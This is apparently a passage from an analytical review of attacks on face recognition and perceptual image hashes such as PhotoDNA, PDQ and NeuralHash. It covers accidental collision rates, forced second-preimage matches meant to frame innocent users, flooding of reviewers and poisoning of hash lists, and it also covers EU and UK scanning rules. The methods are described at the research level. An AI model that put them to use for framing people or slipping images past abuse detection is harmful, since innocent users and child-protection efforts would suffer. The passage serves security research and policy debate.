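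The group also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned its three best guesses with scores. They succeeded with all four pairs they tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. But they edited digital photographs for this test, and nobody wore the glasses in front of a camera.

*Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) cites an experiment with later glasses in which the network misidentified the wearer as the target in an average of 67.58 per cent of video frames.

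### Surveillance cameras and many frames

Most later physical tests without access to the model have focused on avoiding recognition. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) describes a test in which two cameras simulated a surveillance system. The system identified the participants in 47.57 per cent of frames without makeup, 33.73 per cent with random makeup and 1.22 per cent with makeup designed for the attack.

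Being recognised in even 1.22 per cent of frames may be too much for someone who has to stay hidden. If the frames were independent, a camera would have a 71 per cent chance of identifying him at least once in 100 frames. Neighbouring video frames are very similar, so the true figure is probably lower. A system that raises an alert after one match is harder to dodge than one that requires several, but it is easier to fool by impersonation, just as a car that remembers signs is easier to fool into detecting one that does not exist.

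*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports similar success with a printed patch made without access to the model. In most cases, the system scored the wearer's face as more similar to unrelated faces than to his own. That is enough to avoid recognition, but not to impersonate a chosen person.

*FACESEC* tested five face-recognition systems and found that an attacker without access to the target gained much more from knowing its architecture than from knowing its training data. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes attacks with projected light, tested on 50 people, that exposed weaknesses in two open-source systems and a commercial one.

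### Liveness checks

Many identity services add a liveness check, also called presentation attack detection, to confirm that the camera is filming a living face and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. Sharif's group expected such checks to stop most attacks that use masks or downloaded photographs. A check that looks only for signs of life should still accept someone wearing the group's glasses, because the wearer is alive and present, but one that also looks for printed material on the face might not.

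Researchers have since designed attacks to defeat both systems together. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that 3D-printed textures worn on the face can evade both recognition and anti-spoofing checks. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports a physical attack that simultaneously defeated face recognition, a liveness-type check and a detector of morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models, but that rate may not apply to commercial identity services, which may use other models and additional checks.

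The recorded attempts to deceive identity services used simpler methods. ID.me reported masks, deepfakes and borrowed pictures, which liveness checks are meant to catch. Its figure counts attempts, not successes, so it does not show how well the checks worked. The computed glasses, makeup and patches described here all come from researchers' own tests, in which the wearers had consented and no one was accused because of a false match.

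## How known illegal images are recognised, and how often matching errs by accident

Platforms look for known illegal images by comparing a short code computed from each upload, called a perceptual hash, with a list of the known images' codes. Two unrelated images can have matching codes by chance, so the system can flag an innocent person's upload even without an attack.

### From a picture to a short code

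To compute a perceptual hash, a program normalises the picture, for example by shrinking it to a fixed size and removing the colour. It then measures features such as edges or average brightness and reduces the measurements to a short string of bits. To check an upload, the platform compares the upload's hash with each hash on the list of known illegal images, and counts a match if the distance between the two is below a threshold.

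A very simple hash function might divide a picture into four blocks, two on top and two below, and write 1 for each block brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each of the others. Blocks with a brightness of 200, 180, 40 and 60 have an average of 120, so the code is 1100. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels also raises the average by 10, so the code stays the same. But a pale sky over a dark field and a white shirt over black trousers both give 1100 too. Longer codes make such collisions rarer but don't rule them out.

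The distance between two such codes is the number of bits that differ, so 1100 and 1000 are one apart. A higher distance threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more collisions, the same trade-off a classifier's operator faces.

Cryptographic hash functions, which programmers use to check that a file is intact, also turn a file into a short code. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different code, and two different files practically never get the same code by accident. A list of cryptographic hashes therefore catches only exact copies and misses an illegal picture that has been saved again at lower quality.

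### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid and has never published the exact algorithm. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps from public information. PhotoDNA converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares of 6 by 6 pixels. In each square it adds up the rises and falls in brightness separately, horizontally and vertically, which gives four values between 0 and 255. The resulting code has 36 × 4 = 144 values of eight bits each, or 1,152 bits in total.

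The usual measure of distance between two PhotoDNA codes is the L2 norm of their difference. Microsoft has not disclosed its own measure or threshold, but earlier research recommended an L2 threshold between 150 and 175. For example, two codes that differ by 12.5 in each of their 144 values are 150 apart.

PhotoDNA is the most widely used of these systems. The European Commission counts more than 150 organisations that use it. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) lists Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord among its users. The American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which supplies lists of known abuse material, also uses it.

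Facebook (now Meta) released PDQ as open-source software in 2019 so that other platforms could use it. It is based on an older open-source method called pHash and produces 256-bit codes.

In 2021 Apple introduced NeuralHash, which it designed to find known abuse material in photographs that people store in iCloud. NeuralHash passes a picture through a neural network and converts the network's output into 96 bits.

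### Scanning on the server or on the device

Most platforms compute and compare the codes on their own servers. This does not work with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Client-side scanning instead checks the picture on the user's device before it is encrypted.

Apple (2021) proposed splitting the work between the phone and its own servers. The phone would compare each photograph with an encrypted list just before uploading it to iCloud, but the result would be hidden from the phone. Apple's servers could read the results only once an account had about 30 matches. They would then check low-resolution copies of the matching pictures with a second, independent hash, and an employee would look at the copies before Apple reported anyone.

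Critics objected that governments could later extend such a list to political dissent or use it to find journalists' sources. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, but NeuralHash stayed on its devices. Apple replaced the NeuralHash files on Mac computers around the end of 2023 without explanation, and has not said what NeuralHash is for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took their copy of NeuralHash from an iPhone.

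### European and British rules in December 2026

The European Union has argued over scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that critics call "Chat Control". The draft would have let authorities order providers to scan messages, including encrypted ones, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. The European Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages in 2023. The member states now also oppose client-side scanning of encrypted content, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org.

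A temporary exemption from EU privacy law allows providers to scan messages voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306. The Council, which represents the member states, reinstated it in July, and it now runs until April 2028. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that the exemption covers content without end-to-end encryption. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo use it.

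The permanent law was still unsettled in early December, and a negotiating round was due on the 8th. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, but a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council would remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could make client-side scanning possible, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, also from netzpolitik.org.

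In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom announced that more services, including pornography sites, will have to match uploads against lists of known abuse material. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports that all file-sharing services and the largest social networks will also have to search for unknown material with automated tools. Services will have to ban users who share abuse material. The measures still need parliamentary approval, and Ofcom expects them to take effect from early 2027.

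The new British rules seem to require less of encrypted services. A representative of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that compiles lists of known abuse images, said in IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown* that these services must act on the information available to them.

These rules make accidental errors more important. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* notes that a service can remove a matching picture without anyone looking at it. If a service also banned people for a match alone, an innocent user's only protection would be the accuracy of the hash function.

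### Collisions among celebrity portraits

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA without altering any picture to force a match or using knowledge of how the functions work. They computed codes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities and the same number of pictures without people. They chose faces because they are common in abuse material and on phones. They also blurred copies of the portraits, since people who share abuse material may blur faces to hide their identity.

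If NeuralHash's 96 bits were evenly distributed and independent, two unrelated pictures would have a one in 2^96 chance of matching. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, so the first collision would appear after about 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion. Among the unblurred portraits, the first collision appeared after about 2^16, or roughly 70,000.

The pictures without people produced no collisions, which suggests that the collisions result from how NeuralHash handles faces. An evenly distributed bit is 1 for about half of all pictures. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred pictures, 61 did.

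If bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ, and the bits are independent, two pictures have the same code with probability

P = ∏ ( pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)² )

where ∏ means that the terms for all the bits are multiplied together. A balanced bit agrees in two random pictures half the time, while one that is 1 for 80 per cent of pictures agrees 68 per cent of the time. For unblurred faces, this bias alone would bring the first collision forward only to about 2^43.5 pictures.

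Most of the shortfall must come from bits that depend on one another. If the 96 bits came in 48 pairs that always agreed, they would carry only as much information as 48 independent bits. The share of all bit pairs that agreed noticeably more or less often than chance was 0.22 per cent for pictures without people, 14 per cent for unblurred faces and 48 per cent for heavily blurred pictures.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise each result as an effective length, the number of evenly distributed, independent bits that would collide equally often. With an effective length of n bits, the share of N pictures that match at least one other picture in the set is

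q/N = 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^(N−1)

They calculated n from the collisions they had found, then used it to estimate what would happen in larger sets. The second-to-last column of the table follows from the same formula.

| Hash function and portraits | Collisions found | Pictures before the first | Effective length (bits) | Chance that one picture matches any of 10 million others (%) | Share of 100 million pictures with a match in the set (%) |
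|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, unblurred | 12 | 70,000 | 30.7 | 0.55 | 5.46 |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 126 | 6,200 | 27.2 | 6.36 | 48.25 |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 270 | 3,100 | 26.0 | 13.84 | 77.51 |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150, unblurred | 1 | 131,000 | 34.2 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175, unblurred | 32 | 25,000 | 29.2 | 1.6 | 16.1 |

PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit codes guard against accidental matches only about as well as 34 bits would, partly because the threshold accepts codes that are close but not identical. The values in the codes are also unevenly spread. In Steinebach's test on 160,000 pictures they averaged 64, whereas an even spread would average 127.5. Steinebach had earlier found no collision below an L2 distance of 200, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one at 144, or a typical difference of 12 per value.

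Apple told the two researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. The replacement version of NeuralHash did no better, producing the same 12 collisions on unblurred faces but more than 500 with medium blur and more than 1,000 with heavy blur. For PhotoDNA, the researchers used leaked code, and they say the results are accurate for the version Microsoft currently deploys.

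### One picture against a list, or every picture against every other

The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. At an effective length of 34.2 bits, two unrelated portraits have a one in 2^34.2 chance of matching, or about one in 20 billion. The chance that a given portrait matches at least one other rises with the number of portraits it is compared with.

Each portrait in a set of 100 million has almost 100 million others it could match. Dividing 100 million by 20 billion gives 0.5 per cent, so about 500,000 of the portraits would match another in the set. A platform only needs to check each upload against its list. If the list holds 10 million codes, the chance of a false match is 10 million divided by 20 billion, or 0.05 per cent. The platform would flag about 50,000 out of 100 million innocent portraits.

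One false match in 2,000 portraits would still be far too many for a system that reported people automatically. But this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single colliding pair. By the usual statistical margin, the true rate could be more than five times higher or about forty times lower. The rate at threshold 175 is more certain because it rests on 32 collisions, and it would mean 1.6 million false matches among the same 100 million portraits.

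Both estimates also assume that every upload and every picture on the list comes from the same collection of celebrity portraits. Ordinary uploads include food, pets, screenshots and landscapes, and the pictures without people never collided with one another.

### Missed copies

At least 4,629 pictures in the celebrity collection duplicated or closely resembled another one, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted how many of these failed to match. NeuralHash missed about two thirds of them when the portraits were unblurred and more than three quarters when only the faces were blurred. PhotoDNA missed 24.1 per cent at threshold 150 and 17.8 per cent at threshold 175. Because of the 17.8 per cent result, their conclusion that both functions always miss more than 20 per cent is slightly too strong.

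For NeuralHash, the researchers counted only identical codes as matches. They read Apple's documents as saying that close codes would also count, which would mean fewer misses but more false matches.

The researchers also counted two photographs of the same person in a very similar pose as the same picture. A system that looks for copies does not have to match those, so the real rate of missed copies is probably lower, but it may still be well above the less than 2 per cent that Steinebach attributes to a study by NCMEC. Steinebach treats that study with caution because it also reported less than one false match in a trillion, a figure he suspects was partly calculated from assumptions.

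These are misses among pictures that nobody altered to avoid detection. Someone who edits a picture for that purpose can expect a better chance of getting it through.

### One in 50 billion, and one in a trillion

The European Commission reported in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was no more than one in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to Farid's written testimony to the US Congress in 2019, which did not explain how it was measured. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had already set the same rate in 2008 as the maximum for any suitable technology.

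Whether the figure applies to pictures or to comparisons matters a great deal. If it means one false match per 50 billion pictures, as the requirement of 2008 suggests, the estimate of 0.05 per cent is 25 million times higher. Confirming a rate as low as one in 50 billion with the usual 95 per cent confidence would require checking about 150 billion innocent pictures without a false match.

If the claim means one false match per 50 billion comparisons, a picture checked against 10 million codes has a 0.02 per cent chance of a false match. The new estimate is only two and a half times higher, and one colliding pair is too little evidence to establish a difference that small. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses the target by many orders of magnitude, but they compare the target with the share of pictures that collide within large sets, which grows with the size of the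 set. If the claim is per comparison, only the results at threshold 175 clearly contradict it, with about one collision per 600 million comparisons.

Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12 per cent for 2024, after appeals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider this in line with their estimates. But a rate based on appeals presumably measures mistakes among the pictures Meta flagged, while the researchers' estimates measure mistakes among all pictures checked, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

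Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. That figure depended on the threshold of 30 matches as well as on NeuralHash. Apple had compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher than it had measured.

At that rate, a library of five million photographs would contain five false matches on average. If false matches are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion, well below Apple's limit. So the arithmetic is correct, and a few collisions in NeuralHash do not refute it. But the result depends heavily on the false-match rate for a single photograph. If that rate were 0.06 per cent, a library of only 50,000 photographs would contain 30 false matches on average.

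The celebrity portraits imply about that rate for a list of a million codes. If it applied to ordinary photographs and a real list of that length, Apple's test would have found nearly 60,000 false matches instead of three. Perhaps few of Apple's photographs showed faces, or perhaps pictures of abuse resemble people's own photographs much less than celebrity portraits resemble one another. Apple's test is the better guide to an average photo library because it used a real list.

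However, an average can hide accounts at much higher risk. In *ftpsi parameters*, an analysis of Apple's system, Open Privacy objects that outsiders know nothing about the test photographs and that NeuralHash's false match rate may vary between kinds of picture. Different results for faces and other pictures have since confirmed the second objection. False matches within one account are also unlikely to be independent. A parent may keep hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same child, and if one matches by accident, others probably will too.

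Apple separately tested about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography and found no false matches. With a sample that size, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as six in a million, six times what Apple called its worst case. This uncertainty matters more now that Britain wants pornography sites to check every upload against known illegal images.

None of the published collision tests used actual abuse material on both sides of the comparison. The celebrity collection consists mostly of frontal portraits, and more than 70 per cent of the people in it are white, so the rates may differ for other faces and other kinds of picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold abuse material to help with a test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted their paper. According to Apple, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may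 legally possess such material, so independent researchers there cannot run the test without its cooperation.

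## False framing: making innocent images match illicit ones

Unrelated pictures rarely match by chance, but an attacker can alter a harmless picture until its perceptual hash matches that of a known illegal one. The altered picture is called a second preimage. If it turns up in someone's account, the matching system flags that person as the owner of a particular piece of abuse material. An impersonation attack on a camera system can similarly place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

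### From a match to an accusation

To frame someone with a forced match, an attacker also has to get the altered picture into the victim's account and past any checks the platform applies, and someone then has to report the victim. A defence at any of these points can stop the attack.

To make a match, the attacker needs a copy of the hash function and at least one hash from the list. The functions are no longer hard to get, since Meta published PDQ, a working copy of PhotoDNA leaked, and researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's devices. The lists are better protected. Organisations such as NCMEC contractually require platforms to keep them confidential, and Apple planned to put its list on phones only in encrypted form. But Mozilla engineer Eric Rescorla pointed out in his blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* (Educated Guesswork, 2021) that anyone with a listed picture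 and the hash function can compute the picture's hash. Possessing such a picture is a serious crime, which will deter some attackers but not all.

The attack works only if the victim then keeps or forwards the altered picture on a service that scans. Apple's system would have checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so a picture that the victim ignored or deleted would not have counted. On a service that scans everything people send, the attacker's own account may trigger the first match, and the service can use its records to trace where the picture came from. But the victim sees nothing wrong with the picture and so has no reason to delete it.

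Platforms handle matches differently. Apple planned to require about 30 matches, a check with a second hash and a human review before reporting anyone. Platforms that scan on their own servers may act on a single match, but Prokos, Fendley and colleagues note in *Squint Hard Enough* (2023) that a person generally verifies it first. A reviewer who sees that the picture is harmless can dismiss the match.

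If the platform files a report, the police can still look at the picture and clear the victim. But according to Prokos and colleagues, providers often ban the users they report, even when the police decide the match was false. A wrongly banned user then depends on the platform's appeals process.

### Forced matches in NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and PDQ

The largest published test is by Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They took NeuralHash from a Mac and used its gradients to alter 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the list of illegal pictures. They made 90.81 per cent of the ImageNet photographs, including one of a protest march, match a hash on that list exactly.

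The altered photographs closely resembled the originals, averaging 0.965 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most had patches of false colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. A recipient might mistake the patches for poor compression.

For each photograph, the researchers targeted whichever of the 20,580 hashes was already closest. If NeuralHash's codes were evenly spread, a photograph would differ from any particular hash in about 48 of the 96 bits, but from the closest one in fewer than 30. A real attacker might know only one or two listed hashes, and with fewer to choose from, might therefore succeed less often.

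Prokos and colleagues drew 30 pairs of pictures at random from ImageNet and tried to make the first picture's hash match the second's. The attack used only the second picture's hash, so it would also work for someone who had never seen that picture. They tested the leaked copy of PhotoDNA and the public version of PDQ, estimating gradients from repeated trials much as Ilyas's group had done with classifiers.

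All 30 attempts on PDQ succeeded. For PhotoDNA, the paper's text reports 17 successes out of 30 (57 per cent), but its tables give between 83 and 90 per cent for different versions of the attack. With only 30 pairs, the true rate behind the lower figure could be from about 39 to 73 per cent.

The success rates also depend on how close two codes have to be to count as a match. Platforms keep their thresholds secret, so Prokos and colleagues set their own just below the smallest distance between any two of 157 different photographs. A platform that compares millions of uploads with a long list would probably need a stricter threshold to avoid accidental matches.

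The researchers counted two PDQ codes as a match if they differed in at most 90 of their 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, so the attack did not have to change a picture's code very much. They could also make the codes identical, but only by adding heavy visual noise that would make a recipient suspicious.

For PhotoDNA, Prokos and colleagues measured distance with the L1 norm, which adds up the differences between the two codes, and accepted anything below 1,800. If the differences are spread evenly over the code, an L1 distance of 1,800 equals an L2 distance of 150, the stricter of the two recommended thresholds. If the differences are uneven, the L2 distance is larger, so some of the pictures that barely passed might fail on a platform that uses the L2 norm, although the team saw little difference between the two norms in early tests. They got one picture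 down to an L1 distance of 342 with only a slight loss of quality, well within either threshold.

Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, report much stronger results. They derived a mathematical description of PhotoDNA that gave the same outputs as the original on a large collection of test images. The description shows that PhotoDNA is piecewise linear, like many of the neural networks discussed in earlier sections, so an attacker can compute its gradients directly. Prokos and colleagues had believed this was not possible.

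Deryck and colleagues tested their attacks on a large and varied set of images and report success rates at or near 100 per cent. The attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop, compared with about four hours per attempt for Prokos and colleagues. The work is a preprint, so other researchers may not yet have checked it.

| Study | Hash function | Pictures attacked | What counted as a match | Success (%) |
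|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | 10,000 | Same code as the nearest of 20,580 entries | 90.81 |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 30 | L1 distance below 1,800 from one given code | 57, or 83 to 90 |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | 30 | No more than 90 of 256 bits different from one given code | 100 |
| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | A large, varied set | Same code or a close one | Close or equal to 100 |

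Deryck and colleagues' most important advance was producing identical PhotoDNA codes. An operator can respond to near matches by tightening the threshold, but identical codes have a distance of zero, so they match at any threshold.

The experiments in all three studies stop once an innocent image matches an illicit one. Deryck and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it is "easy to incriminate someone" by sending such a picture. Their results support the claim that the picture can produce a match, but whether the match incriminates anyone depends on what the platform does next.

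### Thirty matches by accident and on purpose

Apple's threshold of about 30 matches protects well against accidents as long as false matches are independent. In a library where one false match is expected, their number then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least 30 is approximately

P ≈ e⁻¹ / 30! ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³³

where 30! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 30. Even if every person on earth had such a library, the chance that the system would wrongly flag any of them would be about one in 10²³.

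The number is so small because 30 separate coincidences have to occur in the same library. If someone sends the pictures deliberately, all 30 matches have the same cause, and anyone who can make one matching picture can make 30. The sender has the hash function, so he can check each picture before sending it. The probability that all 30 match is therefore close to 1, however rare accidental matches are. In *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, also on Educated Guesswork, Rescorla calls Apple's calculation fairly reasonable for accidents but says that it "doesn't work at all" against an attacker who knows a listed hash.

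The attack still takes more work because of the threshold, since the victim has to keep and upload 30 altered pictures. If the victim keeps one picture in ten, the attacker has to send about 300. The victim may become suspicious of so many pictures from one source, and each picture is evidence against the attacker.

### A second hash and a human reviewer

Apple said it chose the second hash to reject pictures that someone had altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. It did not rely on the threshold to stop these deliberate attacks.

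This check works only if the second hash stays secret, since an attacker who knew both functions might be able to make an image that matches under both. The second hash is easier to keep secret because it never runs on users' phones. If it did leak, Rescorla notes, Apple could replace it without changing any phone's software.

The second hash also has to make different mistakes from the first, not just produce different codes. Rescorla gives the example of a second hash that scrambles the first one's code. The two codes would look nothing alike, but any two pictures with the same first code would also have the same second one, so the check would catch no false matches. He guessed that Apple's second hash had a structure similar to NeuralHash and wanted Apple to publish how often the two made the same mistakes.

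Prokos and colleagues' results suggest that forced matches do not easily transfer between hash functions. They trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then altered pictures to match targets on these substitutes. None of the pictures matched its target on the real functions, even though the substitutes were trained on those functions' outputs. The researchers tried only one type of network on 30 pairs, so a better substitute might produce some matches. Still, the result supports Apple's idea of a secret second hash, and it contrasts with the high transfer rates between general-purpose image encoders.

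Apple's human reviewers would have decided only whether each low-resolution copy showed abuse. They would not have compared it with the original illegal picture, because Apple did not have the originals. This avoids the danger that reviewers trust the list more than their own eyes. If they saw an innocent picture, such as one of a dog, their instructions were to refer the case to Apple's engineers without disabling the account.

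Human review is therefore the strongest protection against a false report, at least when the altered picture is plainly harmless. Reviewers would be unlikely to mistake the examples in the published studies, such as kayaks, boats and dogs, for illicit images. None of the studies measured how often reviewers make mistakes, and pictures that are unclear at low resolution would be harder to review correctly.

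Review also doesn't protect the victim's privacy. Prokos and colleagues argue that end-to-end encryption exists to keep a provider from seeing messages, so a forced match does harm as soon as it lets an employee open a private picture. The same review reveals much less on a server that already holds every picture unencrypted.

An attacker may want to learn who shares an image rather than have anyone falsely reported. Suppose a government alters a political cartoon to match a listed hash and releases it on an encrypted service where the government can see the alerts. Each alert then identifies someone who forwarded the cartoon. A reviewer who dismisses the case spares that person a criminal charge, but the government has already identified them. Prokos and colleagues point out that spies have worked inside technology companies before, citing the Twitter employees charged in 2019 with spying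 on critics of Saudi Arabia.

### Flooding reviewers with false alarms

Some attackers may want to overwhelm the system rather than harm a particular person. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report on client-side scanning by fourteen security researchers, observes that causing false alarms is a standard way to disable an alarm system. People who trade in illegal pictures could flood reviewers with false matches to hide among them, and protesters could do the same to make scanning unworkable.

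Flooding is easier than framing because participants can upload the altered pictures to their own accounts and don't have to deceive anyone into keeping them. Tools for making such pictures were also available early. According to Abelson and colleagues, anonymous programmers produced second preimages within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published and released a toolkit for making more.

The damage from a flood of false matches depends on the checks a match must pass before it reaches the reviewers. Suppose that 10,000 people each upload 30 altered pictures to a system like Apple's. If the second hash rejects all of them, the reviewers see none. If it rejects none, the reviewers must look at 300,000 pictures, which takes about 830 hours at ten seconds each. That would be a nuisance for a company of Apple's size but would not bring the system down.

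A messaging service that sends every match to a reviewer is easier to overwhelm. Abelson and colleagues calculate that if one message in a thousand caused a false alarm, the largest services would have to assess millions of messages. At ten billion messages a day and one minute per alarm, this would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators for all its content at the time. An attacker would need an enormous number of participants to cause that many false alarms, but far fewer alarms could overwhelm a service with few reviewers.

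Flooding can also make framing easier, because a platform that cannot keep up may spend less time reviewing each picture or let software decide. Either change weakens human review, which is an innocent person's best protection, so the second hash matters even where reviewers are reliable.

### Slipping other content into the hash list

In the third kind of attack, the attacker gets the hash of a harmless picture onto the list. The system can then flag every owner of that picture, without the attacker having sent them anything.

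The simplest way is for a government to order the organisation that maintains the list to add pictures of a banned demonstration or a religious leader. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the list consists of codes and the organisation cannot lawfully show the public the pictures behind them. Abelson and colleagues conclude that such secrecy is incompatible with accountability.

One cited precedent is Green Dam, a program the Chinese government required on all new personal computers in 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for and reported terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement. This is evidence that governments will widen a list of banned material. It is not evidence that anyone has used forged hashes, because Green Dam searched for keywords and did not match altered pictures.

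An attacker without authority over the list could try to deceive the people who maintain it. Prokos et al. and Abelson et al. both describe an attack in which someone alters an illegal picture so that its hash matches that of a harmless one. Reviewers see an illegal picture and correctly add its hash to the list, after which the system flags the harmless picture too. An attacker who knows that someone owns a certain photograph could use this to frame that person, and a government could use it to find everyone who shares a certain image.

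Nobody has published a test of whether a real organisation would accept such a picture. The second-preimage experiments suggest that the attack is technically feasible, since the same method can start from either picture. But the attacker has to obtain illegal material and either pass it to the organisation or leave it where investigators will find it, so he risks being prosecuted himself.

Apple assumed that the lists it received might contain pictures that did not belong there, through error or coercion. It would have used only hashes that at least two child safety organisations in different countries had submitted independently. It also planned to install the same encrypted list on every device worldwide and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. Outside auditors could then confirm that every hash on the list came from at least two of the organisations.

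Rescorla points out that two governments could still agree to add each other's entries, possibly through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The two-source rule also gives less protection against an altered picture that really is illegal, because both organisations may add it in good faith if it circulates widely.

Apple's reviewers were the second safeguard. They would have judged only whether a picture showed abuse, so a harmless picture on the list would not have led to a report unless someone also coerced the reviewers. Apple promised to refuse any request to flag other material. That promise offers less protection in a country whose government can compel the company, and Abelson and colleagues expect that a provider will eventually comply wherever it has substantial sales or staff.

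Some newer lists accept hashes without the pictures. One is run by StopNCII.org, which helps people whose intimate pictures are being shared without their consent. In *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, Microsoft explains that victims can compute a PhotoDNA hash on their own device, so the picture never leaves it. This protects victims, but a recipient who has only the hash cannot check what the picture shows. A malicious user could therefore submit the hash of a news photograph or a rival's portrait.

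Microsoft says it uses "validated" hashes from StopNCII.org, still has people review reported cases, and automates other decisions where appropriate. It now checks Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox against these hashes. A false entry on this list should be less dangerous than one on a list of child abuse material, because the list is meant for finding and removing pictures, but it could still censor a harmless picture.

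### How much the published collisions changed

Rescorla argued in August 2021 that the first forced NeuralHash collisions meant "not much". He wrote that security experts already expected attackers to be able to make them, and that Apple had designed its system accordingly. For him, the only real surprise was that a version of NeuralHash was already on Apple's devices. Struppek and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their own results and called on companies not to install such systems.

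The two positions can be reconciled. Rescorla asked whether the collisions defeated Apple's plan, and they did not, because the plan had two further checks that the experiments did not test. Struppek and colleagues write that people who receive altered pictures "get flagged" without knowing it. Under Apple's plan, flagging someone would have required 30 uploads, and a report would also have required a false match on the second hash and a mistake by the reviewer. Their wider objections, that governments could extend the list and use matches to monitor people, do not depend on a false report.

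Rescorla's argument also applies only to systems with Apple's safeguards. Apple never deployed them, so nobody knows how well they would have worked, and a platform that uses PhotoDNA on its own servers may not have a second hash or a threshold of 30. Deryck and colleagues cut the time needed to make a match from hours to minutes, and they studied the most widely used function, so their results matter more for such a platform than the NeuralHash collisions did.

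Microsoft does not seem to have published a reply to the preprint. According to the news site CyberInsider, the researchers informed the company before publication, and it confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA now in use. CyberInsider does not specify which attacks Microsoft confirmed, so they may not include the second preimages. It also does not mention a planned fix. Replacing PhotoDNA would be difficult because the organisations that hold the illegal pictures would have to recompute every hash on their lists.

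The dispute has since moved into the European negotiations on scanning. As of 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and security researchers had signed an open letter warning that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent users, as The Brussels Times reported in *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*. The signatories say nobody has demonstrated a detection system without this weakness. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, has dismissed such objections as "misconceptions" about how detection works, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2026).

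The experiments support the signatories' point that attackers can force matches, but they do not show how many forced matches would lead to an accusation. That depends on review rules that the European negotiators have yet to settle.

### Framing outside the laboratory

Abelson and colleagues report that people harass journalists by sending them real abuse images and then reporting the journalists to the authorities, but they give no figures on how common this is.

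There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone being framed with a harmless picture altered to match an illegal one. Researchers and programmers testing the functions produced all the forced matches described in the studies, company documents and news reports discussed here.

This absence is only weak evidence that the attack does not happen. A platform that finds a harmless picture behind a match may record it as an ordinary false match without examining how it arose. If the platform closes the account without looking at the picture, the victim may never learn which one triggered the match. The fast attacks on PhotoDNA date only from 2026, and Apple never deployed its system, which prompted most of this research.

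The absence may also reflect a weakness in the attack. An altered picture can fool every automatic check, but anyone who opens it will see that it is harmless. Planted abuse material does not have this weakness because it is illegal, but its recipient can recognise it at once and go to the police, and the sender has committed a serious crime by possessing it. An altered picture is most dangerous when the platform acts before anyone opens it.

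## Concealment: how often altered illicit images pass moderation

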